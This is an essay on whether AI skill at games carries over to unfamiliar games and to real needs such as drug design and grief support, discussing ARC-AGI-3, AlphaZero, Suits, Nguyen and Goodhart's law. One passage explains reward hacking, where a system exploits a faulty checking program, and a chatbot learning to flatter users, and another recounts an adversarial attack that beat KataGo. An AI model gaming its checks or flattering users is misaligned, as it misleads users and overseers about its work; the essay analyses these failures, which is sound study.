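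The claim of almost certain failure soon became outdated. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests for AI, launched ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 unfamiliar puzzle games, no big laboratory's model scored even 1%, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Steam test remains harder. It would include games such as the open-world western Red Dead Redemption, whose missions have clear endings but where a player has to decide what it means to do well as a morally troubled outlaw.

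In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) call for tests in which the rules change without warning, such as a chess game in which the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop. They say most game-playing agents are adapted to one game when they ought to be adaptive. In a small experiment, they fitted two standard learning methods to points on a curve, leaving out a stretch in the middle. The average squared error was about 0.01 on new points from the stretches used in training. Inside the gap it was about 0.42 for one method and 0.29 for the other, though they think a person would fill in the pattern easily. The experiment shows that a good score on familiar material doesn't guarantee a good score on unfamiliar material, but the models were small and simple, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

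### The parts of a job that are easy to score

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the tasks easiest to score differ from the work of a profession. A system can therefore score very well on questions taken from a job without being close to doing the job. This objection applies even if a model's skill carries over perfectly to every similar question, because the model could still miss the parts of the job that no question covers.

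Academic research is a good example. In *Advice for young researchers*, Togelius (2026) writes from experience that AI agents are "in some senses, superhuman" at coding and maths, though two years earlier they were mediocre at one and terrible at the other. He can give an agent a research idea and get back a finished paper. In his field, the paper is typically fairly solid but quite boring, with good experimental statistics, terrible writing and a small advance on a minor problem.

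Checking statistics is fairly easy, but checking whether the problem was worth anyone's time is much harder. Togelius's own job includes even more work that nobody scores. He describes an academic adviser as everything from domain expert and brainstorming partner to secretary and therapist, and he thinks people will need more understanding to guide agents that do more of the work.

But his account also helps the other side. He says the agents' papers are as good as what used to be a respectable first paper by a PhD student, and he expects agents to be much better at designing and running complex research within a year. He is less sure about their writing. If agents went from terrible maths to publishable papers in two years, what they can't do now is a poor guide to what they will soon be able to do. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that agents improved fastest at the parts that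 are easiest to check, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

### Specialists on purpose

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of language models, accept that skill tends to be specialised and see little wrong with it. They criticise the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly defined as AI that can do everything a human can do, and say that humans aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player ever, but a program on a modern computer can easily beat him, and we think he is good at chess because the rest of us are so bad at it.

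Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time, memory or data, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Much of this dispute is about what to call "general", and settling it would not help a drug company decide what to build.

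Goldfeder and colleagues make an engineering argument that might support the view that AI skill stays within defined tasks. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over every task will do worse at each than one that concentrates on a few. Training on one task can even make a system worse at another when the two compete for space inside the model, which is called negative transfer. The researchers point to AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein structures because its developers designed and trained it for that one problem. They doubt that an AI that had to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either.

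So they propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's idea, but they object to his calling it general and using human performance as the benchmark.

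Someone who believes the recipe version could accept nearly all of this, since AlphaFold is one of the recipe's best results. The breadth version is harder to defend, but there is a reasonable defence. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, and that some large models already send different queries to different specialised parts. A single general model might therefore have one part that is good at chemistry and another that is good at listening. Their paper argues for a position and reports no experiments that would settle whether this is possible.

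Their definition also covers only tasks that have "utility", a term they deliberately leave open. This causes little trouble with proteins. But people disagree about what counts as good emotional care, so anyone measuring how fast a system learned it would have to settle that first.

### If a system could learn any game quickly

Most of these criticisms are about skill transfer. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) noted that AlphaGo could not play checkers "without re-training". That qualification allows for recipe transfer, and DeepMind's history has many examples of it. Google DeepMind (2026) recalls that its early Deep Q-Network learned 49 Atari games without game-specific engineering, though DeepMind trained a new network for each. DeepMind presents its later game players as steps towards more general systems. Sceptics call such reasoning the first-step fallacy, a term that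 *Playing With AI* (2026) takes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. It is like counting the first monkey to climb a tree as progress towards a moon landing.

If a system could learn any new game as fast as a person, Chollet's objection to skill gained through extensive training would not apply to it, and it would be the kind of learner Sutskever compares to a 15-year-old. Togelius would probably call it intelligent too, since he wrote in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) that an AI able to play almost any video game, and to create a wide variety of them, would be intelligent "by any reasonable standard". Better systems could make these critics' claims out of date, but that would not show that the critics were wrong about the systems they could see when they wrote.

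The objection about scoring would still hold. Togelius and colleagues note that well-designed games are tailored to human abilities and common sense. A game's designer wants players to find out how to win and makes sure they can tell when they have lost, but diseases have no such designer. A fast learner would need fewer results, which would help a great deal in drug design because a large company could conceivably have fifty finished trials to learn from but never fifty million. Fifty conversations with widowers would be easy to collect, but the system would still need to know which conversations had helped.

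The best reason to think a machine could learn to comfort people without a score is that people learn to do so. Patel made a similar point about research, which students pick up by watching how a mentor thinks. But people may start with something that helps them judge how they are doing. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions work as a kind of value function that evolution built into us. When Patel asked whether a model could pick up the same thing from text, Sutskever said it was possible but not obvious.

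## The case that meeting a need differs from winning a contest

The objection about scoring applies even to a system that learns any new game as fast as a bright teenager. Those who raise the objection think the optimistic argument is wrong to count drug design and emotional care as human-defined tasks, because people don't set the rules of illness or bereavement.

### What the rules of a game are for

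The philosopher Bernard Suits defined what a game is, first in an essay and then in a book, *The Grasshopper* (1978). In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), he starts with a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball ending up in a hole. He adds rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. The players accept these rules just because there would be no game without them. In his short version, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

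Whether an activity is a game depends on the players' attitude as much as the rules. In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas describe a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a machine. His method is inefficient, but he isn't playing a game, because he would much rather use the machine.

Go fits Suits's account well. Each player aims to hold more of the board than the other. Either could do this in seconds by putting down twenty stones at once or sweeping the opponent's stones off the board. The rules allow only one stone a turn, and both players follow them because they want to play Go.

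Curing a patient also has a goal, but nobody adds obstacles to make it interesting. Any safe cure will do, whether it is a pill, an operation, a change of diet or a lucky accident. Medicine does forbid some efficient methods, but for a different reason than games do. A runner avoids cutting across the infield solely because a rule forbids it. Suits remarks that cutting off your head would remove a toothache, and that people rule this out because of its other consequences. The rules of drug trials likewise have a practical purpose, which is to protect patients and to find out whether the drug works. A researcher who found a quicker way to do both would have good reason to want the rules changed.

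Suits makes the same point with two travellers, Smith and Jones, both going from A to C. Smith wants to hear a concert at C. When he learns that a rule forbids him to go through B, and that B is perfectly safe, he starts a petition against the rule. Jones refuses to sign, because he has no particular interest in being at C and is trying to get there before his rival Robinson without going through B. A patient is in Smith's position, because she wants to be well and doesn't mind how elegant the method is.

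This difference partly favours AI. A drug-designing system may use any safe molecule, including one that no chemist would have thought of, and it has no opponent trying to stop it. But it may face a problem with no solution. Suits imagines a race in which runners may not leave the track but the finish line is off it. The race's inventor can correct that mistake, but a disease may have no achievable cure.

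An optimist can reply that people could make the need itself the goal of a contest, with a prize for the first team to cure a particular cancer. Suits would allow this, since he thinks any achievable state of affairs could be the goal of a game. Winning would then mean meeting the need. But no system could practise on such a contest thousands of times, so its developers would have to train it on a proxy, and it would get good at the proxy. The objection therefore depends less on the definition of a game than on the gap between a need and its proxy.

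### Needs and wants

The best-known account of needs as things a person would be harmed by lacking is the philosopher David Wiggins's article "Claims of Need", which takes up a similar remark by Joel Feinberg. Unlike a want, a need depends on what would happen to a person without the thing, not on what he has in mind. A man with undiagnosed type 1 diabetes needs insulin even if he has never heard of it, and a smoker may badly want cigarettes that he does not need.

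Some needs exist only because of an aim. Someone who wants to play the violin needs to practise, but she can escape the need by giving up the violin. Everything a Go player needs in order to win is like this, whereas a diabetic can't escape his need for insulin by changing his plans.

Wiggins added to Feinberg's remark the condition that the harm must follow necessarily. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, thinks Wiggins's account is inadequate, and proposes that to need something is for the quality, or expected quality, of one's life to depend on it in a certain way. The word "expected" matters in medicine. If a drug cuts a patient's risk of a stroke from four in a hundred to three in a hundred, most people who take it would have been fine without it, so it is hard to say that any of them would necessarily come to harm if they didn't take it. But each of them has a slightly better prospect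 with the drug.

On either account, whether something meets a need depends partly on what would have happened without it. The final position on a Go board is enough to show who won. But a widower who began talking to a chatbot in March and feels better in June might have felt better by then anyway, and examining him in June won't settle the question. Researchers have to compare him, or many men like him, with others who had no chatbot.

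His case also shows that "any safe means will do" fits some needs better than others. Colton lists a friend, a toothbrush and rent money among the things people can need in a way that matters. If the widower needs a friend, a pill that removed his loneliness would not meet that need.

Appealing to needs has drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports doubts about whether needs are objective, and a worry that distributing things according to need is paternalistic. If what people need can differ from what they ask for, someone has to judge what they need. A company that built a chatbot to serve its users' needs over their wants would be deciding what was good for them. A user's rating is a poor measure of need, but it leaves that judgement to the user.

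### When a simple score takes over

Games appeal to us partly because players don't have to make such judgements. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) observes that our ordinary goals conflict and are often hard to explain, and that it can be hard to tell whether we have achieved them. In a game we know exactly what we should be doing and how well we have done it. He calls games "an existential balm" for this reason, and worries about what happens when people bring the same clarity to activities that aren't games.

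Nguyen gives the example of a relative's long European holiday with two friends who both wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. He guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

He calls this value capture. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. She finds a simplified version in her surroundings, often a number, and it comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own life. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes Nguyen's shorter version, from an interview about his book *The Score*: "the simplified version takes over". A person can use a score without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel healthier may count her steps for a few months, then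 ask whether she feels better, and drop the counter if she doesn't. She is still making decisions based on her richer idea of health.

Nguyen thinks most official scores are simple for a reason, and he borrows an illustration from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only local people could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it far more convenient for a distant official, but ten acres may or may not feed a family.

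The hide, an old English unit of land, was the amount needed to support a household, whereas an acre is a fixed area that anyone can check. A reward for training an AI system has to be more like the acre, because a machine must apply it to a vast number of attempts. A reward model can take account of more circumstances than a step counter can, but it still has to turn a whole conversation with a grieving man into one number.

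Nguyen thinks clear targets are worth their drawbacks for large shared projects such as vaccination or cutting carbon emissions, but he finds it much harder to see the benefit of everyone pursuing the same precise definition of value in fitness, music or family life. His objection is therefore much weaker against drug design than against emotional care, because almost everyone with a dangerous cancer wants to survive it, while two widows may want entirely different things from a listener.

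### How a measure comes apart from its target

A proxy can also fail when everyone remembers what it stands for. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that now share his name.

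- Regressional: picking the highest score also picks the luckiest errors. The student who comes top of a thousand in an exam is probably very able, but she probably also had a good day.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary values may not hold for extreme ones. Wind gauges can read too low in a storm stronger than their makers designed them for, so their readings no longer track the damage.
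- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal. A teacher who alters her pupils' marks raises the class average without teaching anyone anything.
- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own respond to the proxy. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the British paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

The mechanisms often occur together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example from language models. If informative answers tend to be both good and long, a reward model may learn to score answers partly by their length. Selecting for a high score will then produce longer answers that are no better.

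Reward hacking, Byrnes's main worry, happens when a system under training finds a gap like this between the score and the goal. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a related problem, specification gaming, in which an AI follows the letter of its instructions but not the intent. The AI need not wish to cheat. Under the training rule that assigns +2.65 to one success in eight, an attempt that passes by exploiting a fault in the checking program gets the same +2.65 as a genuine solution, so training makes the exploit more likely next time.

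Suits's runner who cuts across the infield reaches the finish line first without winning, and a race has officials to disqualify her. In training, only the check can catch a shortcut, and the system is being trained to pass that check. Software may pass its tests and still be unusable, and a chatbot trained on its users' approval may learn to flatter them.

### Picking the best of many candidates

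A small calculation shows how much a weak proxy costs even when nothing goes badly wrong. Suppose a company has n candidate drugs and can test only one of them on patients. It scores them all with a quick laboratory test and picks the one with the highest score. Let r be the correlation between the laboratory score and the drug's true value, so that 0 means the score is no guide at all and 1 means it is a perfect one. Assume that both follow a bell curve, and measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate. (About two thirds of candidates lie within one standard deviation of the average.)

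Each drug's true value is then r times its laboratory score plus a remainder that is independent of the score and averages zero. Choosing by score does not improve the remainder, so the expected true value of the chosen drug is r times the expected highest score among n candidates.

| Correlation r | Candidates n | Expected highest score | Expected true value of the chosen drug |
|---|---|---|---|
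| 0.3 | 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Screening 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the expected true value from 0.75 to 1.16. Improving the test from 0.3 to 0.5 raises it more, to 1.25, with only 100 candidates. With the weaker test, the company would need roughly 40,000 candidates to do as well. Drug researchers call a test's ability to forecast results in patients its predictive validity, and this is why they might prefer improving it to screening more molecules.

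A larger search finds a better drug, but that drug also falls further short of its laboratory score. Anyone who took that score at face value would expect 2.51 from the best of 100 candidates and get 0.75. From the best of 10,000, they would expect 3.85 and get 1.16.

All of this involves only the regressional mechanism, and it assumes that the correlation holds however hard the company searches. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this mechanism isn't Goodhart's law. The objection has some merit, since the relationship between the score and the drug's value never breaks down here, and choosing the highest score remains the best policy.

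*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak, which is reassuring. But if very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large true values, the score and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest-scoring candidates.

Testing more candidates can lead to a worse choice. Suppose one candidate in a thousand gives an enormous false reading for some reason unrelated to whether it works. Among 100 candidates there will usually be no false readings, and the chosen drug has an expected value of about 0.68, only slightly worse than before. Among 10,000 there will be about ten, and one of them will almost certainly have the highest score. The company will then pick what amounts to a random drug, with an expected value of zero.

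### What an optimist can say back

Human professionals work to proxies too. A doctor treats high blood pressure because she can't see the stroke it might cause, and a university judges its applicants by their grades. Doctors still cure people, so relying on proxies doesn't rule out success. AI systems therefore need not fail at drug design or care just because they have only proxies to train on.

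This argument is less successful in showing that AI systems will do as well as people with the same proxies. Manheim and Garrabrant note that these effects depend on how strongly the proxy is optimised, and a system trained over millions of attempts optimises it far more strongly than a doctor does. The doctor can also notice that her patient keeps fainting even though his blood pressure is perfect. This keeps her use of the proxy under control, in Nguyen's sense, but plenty of people don't manage it. Nguyen describes law schools that gave up their distinctive missions to protect their place in a magazine's rankings, and students who came to want the "best" school as the rankings defined it. An AI system that could take in everything about the patient, including the fainting, might do better than a professional captured by a proxy.

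If a need is something whose absence harms a person, people can also measure that harm in deaths, relapses, hospital admissions or lost jobs. This is probably the best reply for medicine, and the calculation about candidates supports it. Suppose the company with 10,000 candidates and a test that correlates 0.3 with true value measures its ten highest scorers in patients and keeps the best. The expected value of its choice is about 2.5, compared with 1.16 if it simply takes the top scorer and about 1.5 if it keeps the best of ten drugs picked at random. It would still get about 1.5 if false readings filled the top ten places. Measuring a few candidates in patients can therefore make a large search with a poor proxy much more useful, although testing ten drugs this way is slow and extremely expensive.

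Success is harder to detect in emotional care. A widower who still weeps a year after the funeral may be doing well, and one who has stopped may have withdrawn from everybody. Researchers could compare large groups of bereaved people with and without a chatbot to learn about its average effect, but they would learn much less about which conversation helped which person. A system would need that information to improve from one conversation to the next.

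The last reply is that people can revise a proxy that stops working. Silver and Sutton propose doing this through an outer loop, in which a user's feedback adjusts how the system calculates its score. A good revision raises r, for example from 0.3 to 0.5. This works when people notice in time that the proxy has stopped working, as a drug company will if its high-scoring molecules keep failing in patients.

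The outer loop depends on people noticing when their needs aren't being met, and they may not notice. Nguyen says he has heard many people describe putting on a Fitbit for health or happiness and finding years later that they had forgotten that goal. A user who had forgotten it would report being very satisfied with an assistant that raised her step count, so the outer loop would have nothing to correct. Similarly, a lonely man who had come to judge his friendships by how quickly and warmly people replied might rate a chatbot highly even as he stopped ringing his sister.

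## Does skill at games carry over to unfamiliar games and other tasks?

Games like chess have clear winners, so they are good for testing how far an AI system's skill extends without also having to judge whether its wins helped anyone. DeepMind's programs showed that one training method could produce mastery of many games. Playing an unfamiliar kind of game well, with no training on it, turned out to be much harder, and the best general models were still very bad at it in early 2026.

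### One method, many separate players

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, combined two trained networks with a search through possible moves. DeepMind trained one of them, the policy network, on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose the moves it had played in games it won. DeepMind used these games to train the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead along the moves its policy network favoured. It evaluated the resulting positions by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game played to the end.

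AlphaZero learned without human games, using a single network to suggest moves and predict the winner. For example, in one chess position the network might give a knight move 50%, a bishop move 30% and a pawn move 20%. The program then runs 800 short searches, each of which tends to go further into the moves that have turned out well so far. It ends up trying the bishop move 560 times, the knight move 200 times and the pawn move 40 times. These shares (70%, 25% and 5%) are a better guide than the network's first guess because they take account of what each move leads to. Training therefore adjusts the network towards them, and towards predicting who won the game. The better network improves the next search, and the cycle repeats. After 44 million practice games, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

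This procedure isn't specific to chess, but the search needs the exact position that follows each move, so DeepMind had to supply the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) describes MuZero, which learned its own model of how a game works. Instead of predicting what the screen would look like, the model predicted only what the search needed: the immediate reward, the likely best move and how well the game would turn out. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

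MuZero still had to practise in the real game, and DeepMind trained a new network for each game. Training on one Atari game took 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play at normal speed.

Poker is hard for this kind of search because the value of a bet depends on what the opponent believes about the cards she can't see. *Student of Games* (Schmid and colleagues, 2023) added methods from game theory for reasoning about hidden information, so that one algorithm could learn chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose position they rarely see. It beat the strongest openly available poker program but was much weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go. It too needed separate training for each game.

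The method has also worked outside games. DeepMind used MuZero to decide how to compress YouTube videos, which reduced the data needed for the same quality by about 4% on average. AlphaTensor, which is based on AlphaZero, treated the search for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers as a single-player game. For four-by-four grids, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a method that needs 47 multiplications, down from 49 in the best method known since 1969. In both cases, engineers first restated the problem so that a program could score every attempt exactly. Both are good examples of recipe transfer, and both meet Wei's condition for it, that the results be easy to check.

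### A champion with a blind spot

A system's skill may not even cover the whole of the game it trained on. KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using a small share of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

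The attacker beat KataGo without playing Go well. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't react until it was too late to save the stones, although a decent human player would have seen the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

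KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence, along with repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

KataGo would still beat almost everyone who didn't know the trick. But self-play had produced few rings, so even after millions of games KataGo had a large weakness that nobody noticed until someone looked for one. Although nobody is trying to trick a drug-design program, a patient with a rare combination of illnesses may be as unlike its training examples as the ring was unlike KataGo's.

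### Practising on a whole family of games

Researchers can try to prepare a system for unfamiliar games by training it on many different ones. DeepMind did this with XLand, a three-dimensional environment in which software generates millions of games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the Open-Ended Learning Team reported that its final agents had trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. An agent might have to hold a purple ball near a yellow pyramid while another agent tried to stop it. The researchers then tested the agents on games that were not used in training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents scored in all the generated test games except a handful that were impossible even for people.

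The trained agents did well at games they had never played, so their skill did transfer. But every game had the same kinds of objects, the same physics and the same way of stating the goal, which the agents could always read. In a 2023 follow-up, DeepMind hid some of the rules, such as what happens when two objects touch, so agents had to experiment to discover them. They adapted to new tasks about as quickly as human players did.

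XLand is the best early support for the breadth version of the optimistic argument, at least within one family of tasks, because it shows that training on varied tasks can teach a system to explore and adapt. But nobody would expect an agent trained in XLand to play chess or choose a medicine.

### Whether chess makes children cleverer

People are the usual proof that general learners are possible, but do they become general by winning games? Chess is the best-studied case, because many schools have taught it in the hope of improving pupils' mathematics. *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies and found that children who had chess lessons did better than those who hadn't by 0.34 standard deviations overall, 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. The overall difference would put the average chess pupil ahead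 of about 63% of the comparison group.

But most of the comparison groups had simply continued with their normal lessons. Children may do better for a while with any new activity and an enthusiastic teacher. To separate this effect from that of chess itself, researchers need an active control group, which learns a different but similar activity. Sala and Gobet did this in an experiment with 233 pupils, some of whom had 25 hours of chess while others learned draughts. The chess group did no better at mathematical problems than the draughts group or the pupils who got neither. In a second, smaller experiment with Go in place of draughts, chess again had no significant advantage.

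Their later reviews found the same pattern in music lessons, memory exercises and video games. The benefit to distant skills shrank as the controls improved, and was close to zero in the best-controlled studies. A randomised trial in a hundred English primary schools found no benefit to mathematics a year after chess lessons.

Chess players score somewhat better than other people on reasoning tests, probably because people who reason well are more likely to take up chess and stay with it. So, as Chollet argues, we can learn something about a person's general ability from her chess, even if chess did not give her that ability.

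The studies count against the idea that strategic thinking learned in one game is a general skill that a player can use anywhere. They don't refute the breadth version, because a child who spends 25 hours on one game is very different from a model that trains on thousands of tasks. Training may also change a model far more deeply than a term of chess changes a child.

### Games with no instructions

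ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's collection of 135 games, directly tests whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the games' designers tried to keep out knowledge that players could have picked up elsewhere. They banned numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go", and relied on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, collide and fall. They treated two games as too alike if a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran programs that pressed keys at random for a million steps, to check that this could not beat any level after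 the first. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The score depends on the number of actions as well as on winning. For each level, the foundation divides the human baseline by the number of actions the system took and squares the result. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the example of a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline and keeps 25% of the credit. If it takes ten times as many, it keeps 1%, so trying everything until something works scores almost nothing. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

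*Schema* (2026) explains that later levels count for more. Suppose a game has six levels, each weighted by its number, so the weights add up to 21. A system that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck earns 6/21, or about 29%. If it takes twice as many actions, it earns about 7%. A system can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still get a low score.

ARC Prize often says that people solve 100% of the games, meaning that each game was solved by at least two people, not that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played in supervised sessions in San Francisco, with one attempt per game. All ten people who tried one of the games solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. Across the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%.

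The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes people who gave up or ran out of time, so the baseline is a little harder to match than an average person's performance. The baseline was originally the second-best player's total, but the foundation changed this in April 2026, partly because one lucky early choice could set an unfair standard. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that efficient play on one level could make up for slow play on another.

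### From half a percent to a full score

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the top-scoring model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by two slightly later models and explains why they failed. The models often noticed what a key did without working out why it mattered. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

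Winning a level did not always help with the next one. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but the model, now more confident in its mistake, kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Skill at ARC Prize's earlier puzzles carried over surprisingly badly to its interactive games. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a pattern and leaves the solver to complete another. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 97.5% on the first set of puzzles and 92.5% on the second, but at only 7.78% on the games. Two weeks later, in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the games, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software around the model.

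| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC Prize's Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

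The Standard figures for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's results for the year. ARC Prize's own table lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without specifying the harness, but its entries for the other recent models match their Provider Adapter scores.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now finds that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. It had expected people to stay more efficient even when AI could solve the games.

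Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It recorded the state of each game in its own shorthand, listing the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the remaining moves. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, added rules for fighting guards, and then modelled how the patrols moved. ARC Prize (2026) reported that a small model from Tufa Labs, which treated each game as a programming problem, had already led the foundation's open contest in the summer. Programming skill seems to transfer to unfamiliar games, which supports the breadth version more than AlphaZero did.

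Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

### The argument about harnesses

About five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that ARC Prize's harness made its models look worse than they were. OpenAI said the harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record of play when it grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

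François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, acknowledged that letting each company choose its own settings could make comparisons less fair. He told The Decoder (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*) that this was acceptable if everyone reported the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but it still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write.

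The Standard score is surely better for comparing different companies' models, and by that measure Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra in November, even though Astra had a perfect score with the adapter. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players also kept their memories between moves and the adapter gives the model no hints about the games. Memory made a large difference to Astra's score, which ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across OpenAI's reasoning effort settings with the Standard harness but never fell below 96.7% with the adapter.

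Engineers built the adapter, and the model was much less capable without it. This is a fair reason to doubt how independent the system is, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can learn new games, because a company that uses the model will use the better software too.

### How much came from practice on similar games

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in a new game but not the practice it had beforehand. A model trained on a million similar puzzle games could score 100% and still be a slow learner by Chollet's standard.

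Chollet's foundation believes that something like this happened to its earlier tests. Its paper describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve new puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating this until it had covered nearly every kind of puzzle. As evidence, the paper quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code, although nobody had given it the code or named the test. The foundation keeps the games it uses for official scores private, but a company can still train on games that resemble the public ones.

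Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, offers some independent evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as two rival models, and improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought these results were what one would expect if Anthropic had trained the model on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what was in the training data.

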